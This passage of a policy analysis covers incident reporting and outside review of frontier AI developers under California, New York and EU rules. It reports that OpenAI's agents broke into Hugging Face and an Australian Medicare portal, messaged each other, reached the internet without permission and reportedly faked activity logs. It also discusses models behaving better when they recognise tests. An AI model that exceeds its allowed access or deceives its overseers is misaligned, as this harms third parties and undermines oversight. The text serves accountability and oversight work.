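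Cal OES, which normally deals with emergencies such as fires and earthquakes, receives the summaries through a portal run under its Cybersecurity Integration Center. Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statutory requirement but offers no template. Companies therefore have no common format, and officials can't easily compare their summaries.

SB 53 gives Cal OES few instructions for handling the summaries it receives. The agency must review developers' incident reports, may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and must publish anonymised information about those reports every year from 2027. None of these provisions mentions the internal-use summaries. The agency can presumably read the summaries, but the act doesn't require it to, and its lawyers might hesitate to send a worrying one even to the attorney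 general, the only official who can seek a penalty.

Little about the filings is public. The duty to file began in January 2026, so a company on the default schedule should have sent three summaries by the end of September. Cal OES's page lists neither the number of filings nor the companies that made them. An outsider can't tell whether every large developer has complied or whether the summaries contain useful information.

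New York's office, DIGIT, has more ways to use the summaries. It can pass them to other government bodies at its discretion, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so it could send a finding about hacking to people who understand hacking, as Kolt and colleagues suggested. It will also publish an annual report with observations on the safety of frontier models and recommended changes to the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. That report could make public some of what DIGIT learns from the summaries without identifying a company.

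The office is new. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, though other staff in the department were already working on the law and the state planned to hire more. Gilman was previously general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a security and compliance company, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and a team to enforce the law, but officials had not announced the office's size.

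It takes technical expertise to judge whether 50 planted attempts are a fair test of a monitoring system. Some of that expertise may come from a new research centre at Binghamton University. According to The Paypers, the centre is backed by $55 million in donations and capital, and will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. New York would have to authorise the centre's staff before they could also help with the confidential summaries.

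The amount of reading should be manageable. Ten companies each sending a one-page summary every quarter would produce 40 pages a year. If one summary in four raised a serious question, and two specialists spent two weeks on each, the follow-up would take 40 person-weeks, or most of one person's working year. That is far less staff time than the EU's AI Office needs for full Model Reports. Even a small office could do this work if it hired the right people, though recognising which summaries to question would be harder.

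The first full quarter's summaries aren't due until 30 April 2027. Before then, DIGIT could use its rule-making power, which Cal OES lacks, to publish a one-page template covering the subjects in the example above. Companies would probably send California the same page, since they would already have written it.

Both states could also publish the names of the companies that filed each quarter, but they should do this only for the regular filings. If a company also had to report within 14 days of using a much riskier model, as Delaney and colleagues propose, competitors would learn from the date of that extra report that the model existed.

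## Incident reports and the people affected

Quarterly summaries suit risks that build up slowly. After an incident, the people who need to replace a password, shut down a server or warn customers may have only days to do it, and they often don't work for the company whose model caused the incident.

Two incidents in 2026, both involving models that OpenAI was using internally, show why it matters who learns of an incident and when. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which noticed within days. In June, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not know for almost twelve weeks.

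### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

The dates for OpenAI come mostly from its August technical report, and those for Hugging Face from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | – |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to the agents' messages during a hacking evaluation, and let the evaluation continue | – |
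| 5–6 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal software server, and shut it down | OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the server software, about the flaw |
| 11–13 July | Nobody connected the agents with an attack on another company | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by AI agents and told law enforcement, but didn't know whose model it was |
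| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face was still looking for the source |
| 20 July | Staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible | OpenAI told Hugging Face, whose records matched |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public learned who was responsible |

On 27 June, the people best placed to prevent the attack were at OpenAI, and they could have stopped the evaluation without telling anyone outside. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the importance of the messages wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incidents. A duty to report externally might have helped indirectly, by making someone senior decide whether to report.

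By May, agents had found six login tokens on the open internet that belonged to Hugging Face users, and had used them to create material on the Hugging Face site. If Hugging Face had been warned then and given a list of the tokens, it could have cancelled them. But it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI noticed this activity at the time, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting it to the July attack.

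Hugging Face could respond to the attack without knowing who was responsible. It replaced credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and advised users to change their access tokens. OpenAI's call on 20 July still mattered, because OpenAI could stop the evaluation and knew where the agents had stored what they took.

### An email to the wrong inbox

Almost 100 pages of documents released to the Australian parliament show what happened in the Medicare case, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agent, researching medical spending, got into the portal early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California).

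| Date in Australia | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved public and non-public data, and nobody noticed |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident after reviewing past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived |
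| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw, told the country's cyber intelligence agency and took the portal offline |
| 17 September | The agency briefed the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute were told |
| 24 September | The public learned of the incident |

The public therefore waited 97 days to learn of the incident. OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to record it, OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the agency, and the government took another 14 to tell the public.

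The 29 days are hard to defend. Only Services Australia could close the hole in its portal, and anyone else who found the hole could have used it in the meantime. If the chance of that was h on each day, the chance over d days was

1 − (1 − h)^d.

With an illustrative h of 1 percent, the risk over the 34 days from 12 August until the portal went offline is about 29 percent. If OpenAI had told the agency within three days and the agency had still taken five to respond, the risk would have been about 8 percent. OpenAI had moved faster in July, when it told JFrog about a flaw the day after finding the damage.

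Some of the delay came from the form of the notice. OpenAI sent it at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox where the agency collects security tips from the public, and described the incident as a "security vulnerability". The email disclosed that a model had read files on the server, but staff handled it as a tip to verify and rated the incident "low" in impact. A phone call to the agency's head of security, saying that OpenAI's agent had broken into the portal in June, would probably have received attention that morning.

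Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but said its models' activity had involved several Australian government websites and services.

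### What the three sets of rules require

Under California's SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, a critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
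- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The fourth event doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. It is also the only one a developer might have to report before anybody is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same term, and the rest of the amended act follows California's law closely, so the comparison below assumes that it defines the term similarly. The EU column combines the AI Act's definition of a serious incident with the reporting schedule in the Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute summarises.

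| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four events above | Probably much the same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | When the company determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When the company learns that its model was involved |
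| Recipient | Cal OES, the state's emergency office | DIGIT, the new state office | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Later reports | Optional corrections | Optional corrections | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Publication | Anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | No routine publication of individual reports | No routine publication of individual reports |

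Both states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's reporting deadline is also stricter than California's because the 72 hours can start while the company is still investigating, according to the National Law Review. In California, a company could argue that it hasn't discovered a critical safety incident until its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition.

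### Would either incident have counted?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Three of the four events plainly did not meet the threshold, since nobody was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic.

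The provision on deception is harder. The act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, though KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack assigned targets, and nobody had asked them to hide from OpenAI. According to Mission Local, an outside investigation by METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. An attorney general could argue that this was deception outside the exclusion. She would still have to show that it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reply that agents looking for test answers demonstrated no such risk.

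The doubt about how the AI Act applies to models still in testing also arises here, because an unreleased research model did most of the hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part, in a version with fewer safeguards. A court would have to decide whether that version counts as the released model, and then whether the harm to Hugging Face was serious enough.

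The table gives the likely answer under each set of rules, assuming all three had been in force and applied to OpenAI. The dates show when a report would have been due if the incident had qualified, counting from 20 July for Hugging Face and 12 August for Medicare.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not reportable, though the deception provision is arguable (4 August) | Almost certainly not, without evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI (27 August) |
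| New York | Probably the same answer (23 July) | Probably the same answer (15 August) |
| European Union | Uncertain, because of the unreleased model and the type of harm (4 August at the latest) | Probably not, because it involved an internal agent and an Australian agency (27 August at the latest) |

OpenAI would have met every reporting deadline for the Hugging Face incident if its public announcement had counted as a report. For the Medicare incident, it would have been late under every rule, and two weeks late even under California's.

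In the Hugging Face case, the reporting period would have started earlier if the alert of 27 June had counted as an incident. New York would have received a report by 30 June, eleven days before the attack began, and California's deadline would have been 12 July, during the attack.

### Nobody has to tell the victim

Even if both incidents had been reportable, none of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or Services Australia. Under SB 53, Cal OES may pass a company's report to others in the state or federal government, but the act doesn't mention affected organisations or foreign governments. A report filed with Cal OES on 27 August might therefore not have reached Services Australia while the Medicare portal remained open.

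The 24-hour rule comes closer to what Australia needed. The developer must warn whichever authority suits the incident, and the act doesn't require that authority to be American. But the rule applies only when somebody may soon die or suffer serious injury.

Breach-notification laws don't fill the gap. California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, as KQED notes, so the duty to notify falls on the victim, which may not know that anything happened. The EU's data protection law similarly gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator after it learns of a breach of personal data. These laws could have helped Hugging Face's customers if the attack had exposed their data, because Hugging Face knew about the attack and had promised to contact anyone affected. They would have done little for users of the Medicare portal between June and September. If the agent saw no personal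 information, as OpenAI believes, a law about personal data might not have applied.

Other legal powers work more slowly. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. States can use these powers to establish what a company knew, but only once someone knows there is something to ask about.

If a developer has reason to believe its model got into another organisation's systems, the law could require it to tell that organisation directly within 24 hours. If the organisation is a foreign government body, the developer should also tell that country's cybersecurity agency, which can find the right official faster than the developer can. Companies may fear that an early notice will count against them in court, so a legislature could provide that the notice is not an admission of liability, while leaving the victim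 free to sue over the intrusion.

Companies would also have to prepare to report incidents. In its index of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute found no frameworks for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and named contacts at the relevant government agencies. That is only the company's own account, but a list of contacts takes little effort to make, and one could have helped OpenAI in September.

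### A short notice now and a full report later

A company that reports within a day will get some things wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several corrections to early public accounts of the Hugging Face attack. One edit weakened a claim that the agents had been looking for an answer key. OpenAI also clarified that its next model, Astra, was not involved, and that two other incidents were separate. Dubach argues that corrections are not a sign of failure as long as they are dated, because readers can then see what each organisation knew at the time.

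None of those errors would have stopped Hugging Face from protecting itself. A victim needs to know which system the agent entered, when, what it may have taken, whether it can still get in, and whom to call. The developer can usually say something about each of these before it understands why the agent entered the system.

Legislators and other developers need the explanation, which takes longer to produce. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, AI executives were demanding more detail, and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). The report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the announcement. Its most important disclosure was that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). California's legislators had held their hearing 16 days before the report came out, without the full chronology.

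The EU's sequence of an initial report, regular updates and a final report suits both needs better than a single deadline. SB 53 says only that a developer "may" file an amended report when it learns more. A company could therefore send a short, honest first report, discover a month later that the incident was much worse, and have no explicit duty to say so. Requiring corrections would let California shorten its 15-day deadline without expecting companies to investigate faster.

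Developers can sometimes tell the public about an incident later than they tell the victim. On 18 September, the head of security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Secrecy made sense while the security hole was open, because an announcement would have drawn attackers to it, but by then the portal had been offline for three days. A law could set a publication date, such as 14 days after the victim has closed the hole, so that two organisations can't agree to wait indefinitely to avoid embarrassment.

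### How many incidents should officials hear about?

A definition that excludes both of these incidents is too narrow, and OpenAI now agrees that SB 53 should cover more. In August it asked California to extend the act to models in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's wording would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face, and probably the Medicare incident too, because the agent in that case read internal files. But the proposal, as The Next Web describes it, doesn't give the victim a right to be told.

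A much broader definition could give officials more minor reports than they could handle. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If a company made a billion runs a year and one in a million involved an attempt to get past a restriction, it would have 1,000 incidents to report. At half a day each, reading them would keep more than two officials busy for a full year. Important reports might wait in a queue, much as OpenAI's email waited in Services Australia's inbox.

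Officials therefore need a way to decide which reports to deal with first. The Carnegie Endowment guide to SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists this among California's main design choices and urges the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who helped write the guide, has since joined Cal OES, so the office has at least one person who has thought about the problem.

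News reports that reached the Australian minister's office in September said OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. These deadlines depend on how much work OpenAI has left to do. It would be more useful to base them on whether someone outside the company can still prevent harm.

| What happened | Who should hear, and when |
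|---|---|
| A model got into another organisation's systems | That organisation within 24 hours, and the state within 72 hours |
| A model got past its developer's own controls but affected nobody else | The state within 15 days, with repeated cases in one report |
| A model tried to get past a control and failed | The state, as a count in the quarterly summary of internal use |

Under such a scheme, a report of the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May would have reached the state by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. An official who understood the report could have asked what OpenAI had done to stop it happening again. Reports of near misses are therefore worth the extra reading, even though most near misses lead to nothing.

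### What the public has seen so far

Neither incident became public through a statutory incident report. Hugging Face and OpenAI published their own accounts of the July attack, and Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach. The detailed chronology of the breach came out two months later because a senator asked for the documents.

Individual reports to Cal OES are exempt from records requests, and officials may redact them before legislators see them, according to CalMatters (2025). At an August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. No official summary is due before January 2027.

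The first summary will cover only critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. Under its reading of the law, the office could truthfully report that there were none in 2026.

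## Outside reviewers who see what the public cannot

A company may have good reasons to keep evidence from the public, but readers then have to take its word for what the evidence shows. The company can reduce this problem by letting an outside reviewer with the right expertise read the restricted material, ask questions about it, and publish a conclusion that leaves out the secrets. A legislator without access to the company's internal data can then learn whether an expert who has seen it believes the company's claim that risk is low.

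STREAM allows a small version of this, in which an outside reviewer attests to a single hazardous test. METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face attack, has gone further and reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk.

### What Anthropic showed METR

The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the process more fully. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 acting on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. On 11 February 2026, it gave a small team at METR the full text, including five passages missing from the public version. METR also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.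 Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR published reviews of both versions on 12 March.

METR could check the redactions, which readers of a framework published under SB 53 can't do. It found Anthropic's stated reasons for them broadly accurate, although one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. Some information from another passage could have been made public with little harm. METR also reported that the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions, so readers have some assurance that Anthropic wasn't hiding its worst evidence there.

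METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but found significant problems in the analysis behind it. Anthropic had not examined in depth whether the model recognised tests and behaved better during them, and it had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. METR acknowledged that its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable evidence by March, but it was not available when Anthropic decided to release the model.

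The review also made public some facts that Anthropic had left out. An automated scan of Anthropic's training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed on 4 percent of them. Staff then did a basic check of those tasks, which substantially reduced METR's concern. Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported, which made the model seem slightly safer but Anthropic's other experiments slightly less reliable.

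After the revision, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Someone who reads only Anthropic's report therefore benefits from the review too.

### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrected a more important piece of evidence. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating dangerous research because it could not replace the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

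Five of the 16 had at first given a less reassuring answer. Anthropic disclosed this in its system card and explained that the five had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds when it followed up. But METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 employees thought the model unlikely to meet the threshold, and one had not given a clear view.

Even those fifteen answers provide little assurance. The lowest option on the form was a chance of less than 50 percent within three months, so fifteen people who all put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answers. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent. It also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure on those employees.

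METR (2026), in a summary of the original review, concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low. This explanation is more useful to a regulator than simple agreement, because the regulator learns that the same kind of survey would not be enough for the next model.

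METR began this review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had been using a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, internally for ten weeks, but neither Anthropic's report nor METR's review covered it.

In October, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's next risk report, from August. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR again questioned the methods but agreed that the risk was low.

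### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence removed

METR had much greater access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and withheld a small amount of other information.

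METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reader who had only the public version could not have known this.

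Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose what access it had, that Anthropic had redacted the report, and whether a finding depended on the missing material. As Infobae puts it, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by arguing that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and that revealing them could show other developers how to reproduce it. That is a good reason to hide the techniques, but a weaker one to hide the size of the speedup, since a rival would learn little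 from it about how to achieve the same gains. Yet KSL reports that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration.

The study still gave outsiders something specific to ask about. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to her to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against that framework.

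### An audit of compliance is not a finding of safety

An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety framework without judging whether its model is safe. For example, a company might promise to withhold any model that helps more than 20 percent of novices pass a dangerous laboratory task. If the auditor confirms that the company ran the test properly and that 15 percent passed, she can truthfully certify compliance. A 15 percent pass rate might still be dangerous, because she checked the result against a threshold the company chose.

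METR's reviews address the harder question of whether the evidence supports the company's claim about risk. A legislature can more easily require a compliance audit, because the auditor can check the company's records against a written standard.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 under SB 315. Illinois lets each company write its own framework, so an auditor who checks compliance with it can't hold the company to a stricter standard.

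Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company supplemented its Responsible Scaling Policy with a weaker compliance framework that has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. If Calvin is right about the framework's contents, an auditor could find that Anthropic had fully complied with it even though the company had departed from the broader policy.

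California regulates auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. Mondaq describes a system with two tiers:

- Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI company's controls for compliance with California law must register with the state from January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the company in the previous 12 months.
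- Under SB 813, an auditor can apply for a government credential as an Independent Verification Organization (IVO) by demonstrating expertise in assessing AI risks. A company's decision to have an audit under this law is relevant in a lawsuit over harm from its model, but doesn't settle the case.

The lawsuit provision gives companies a reason to volunteer, though nobody yet knows how much weight courts will give it. If courts give it a lot of weight, a company might look for the least demanding auditor who qualifies.

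An AB 1405 audit report must include the results, supporting documentation, remedies for any deficiencies and a signed statement of compliance. It must also describe the audit's limitations. That would be a good place to explain that the auditor did not judge whether the company's thresholds were safe, since many readers will assume otherwise.

On 18 September, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up both laws. The state must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors the same year (Mondaq gives both May and December as the deadline). The order also asked experts whether IVOs should work on site at frontier companies and verify their safety frameworks and risk assessments. In November, Newsom called for independent testers, but that proposal is not yet law.

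### Reviewers inside the company, by invitation

In a September essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies and suggested METR as one. Anthropic committed to the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI, and KSL reports that he supported giving evaluators access similar to an employee's.

McCandlish explained that METR's November study had begun well before that pledge and was separate from the embedded evaluators. His statement did not name them or give their terms of access, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the evaluators will be able to publish an unwelcome finding.

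The White House accord of 29 September is broader but vaguer. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, so a company could go back on its promise and dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer examines | Must the company take part? | Status in November 2026 |
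|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews | The company's argument about risk and some of its restricted evidence | No | METR published the latest on 5 November |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent audit each year | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | Starts in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Controls needed to comply with state law | No | Register and IVO criteria due in 2027 |
| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the company, with access like an employee's | No | Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to accept them |
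| White House accord | Left to an external auditor | No | Signed, without legal force |

### Would the reviewer have objected?

Agreement from a reviewer means little if she would have agreed anyway. Let p be the probability, before the review, that a company's claim is misleading. Let d be the chance that the reviewer publicly objects to a misleading claim, and f the chance that she wrongly objects to a sound one. If she raises no objection, the probability that the claim is misleading becomes

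p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose a claim has a 20 percent chance of being misleading, and a reviewer would object to a sound claim 10 percent of the time. If the reviewer would expose a misleading claim 80 percent of the time and raises no objection, the chance that the claim is misleading falls to about 5 percent. If the reviewer would expose a misleading claim only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 18 percent, so readers learn almost nothing. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are therefore a good reason to take its agreement seriously.

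A reviewer who depends on the company for income has a reason not to object. METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. It relies on donations, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But companies give it access to models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and could lose if they stopped cooperating. Commercial auditors will presumably charge the companies they audit. California's ban on conflicting interests can't sensibly exclude every ordinary fee, because few firms would then do the work.

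**Choice of reviewer.** Anthropic invited METR, and a company that can choose its reviewer can choose a gentler one next time. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August risk report but had not done so. A state could go further by assigning a registered auditor to each company and charging the companies for it, much as New York charges large developers for its new office.

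**Publication.** In the two reviews from spring 2026, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication. It asked only for one rewording, in the first review. METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. The companies that took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve publication, though METR warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

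The November study shows that a company can keep readers from most of the evidence without having a veto. A law could let companies redact trade secrets but not the reviewer's conclusions, and require that the full report go to a government body that can keep it secure. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

**Length of access.** METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. If METR had stopped after three weeks, about as long as it spent on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it might have published a different conclusion. An embedded evaluator would have more time and could notice changes between reports, but may grow reluctant to criticise people she works with every day.

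*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels that would make such differences clear to readers. They range from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that can withstand attempts at deception. METR's spring reviews seem closer to the bottom of that scale, because they were short and relied heavily on what Anthropic chose to provide. For example, METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations to the employee survey. A high assurance level would not mean that a model was safe, because the level reflects confidence in the reviewer's findings, and those could be that the model is dangerous.

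**Supply of reviewers.** METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons and acknowledged that it lacks expertise in those fields. If ten companies each needed two reviews a year, and each review took one team 11 weeks, the work would occupy about five teams full-time. That seems achievable for METR's kind of study, but each company would also need specialists in biology and cybersecurity. California's ban on auditors reviewing their own work will shrink the pool further, because many of the people who could judge a test helped to design it. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, according to their Carnegie Endowment guide to SB 53.

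Adding reviewers also creates more places from which secrets can leak. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but companies will want stronger protection before they give a reviewer their most valuable data.

### Employees who know what the reviewer was not shown

Every reviewer described so far depends on the company for much of the evidence. If a company left the worst results out of the files it handed over, the reviewer might notice a gap, but an employee who had seen the original files would know. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk probably covers statements to a reviewer, so an employee could report the omission to California's attorney general as a violation.

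Whether the law protects her depends on her job. SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover only certain safety staff, and the person who notices missing results could easily be a data engineer or a contractor. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted. Newsom's proposal to cover contractors and former employees might still leave out the data engineer.

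The act also doesn't list outside reviewers among the people an employee can safely report to. An employee who told METR that a chart was misleading might have to rely on other laws for protection. California could extend the protection to anyone who helps prepare evidence for an audit, and let them speak directly to the registered auditor. The auditor could then check what they said against the company's files while she still had access to them.
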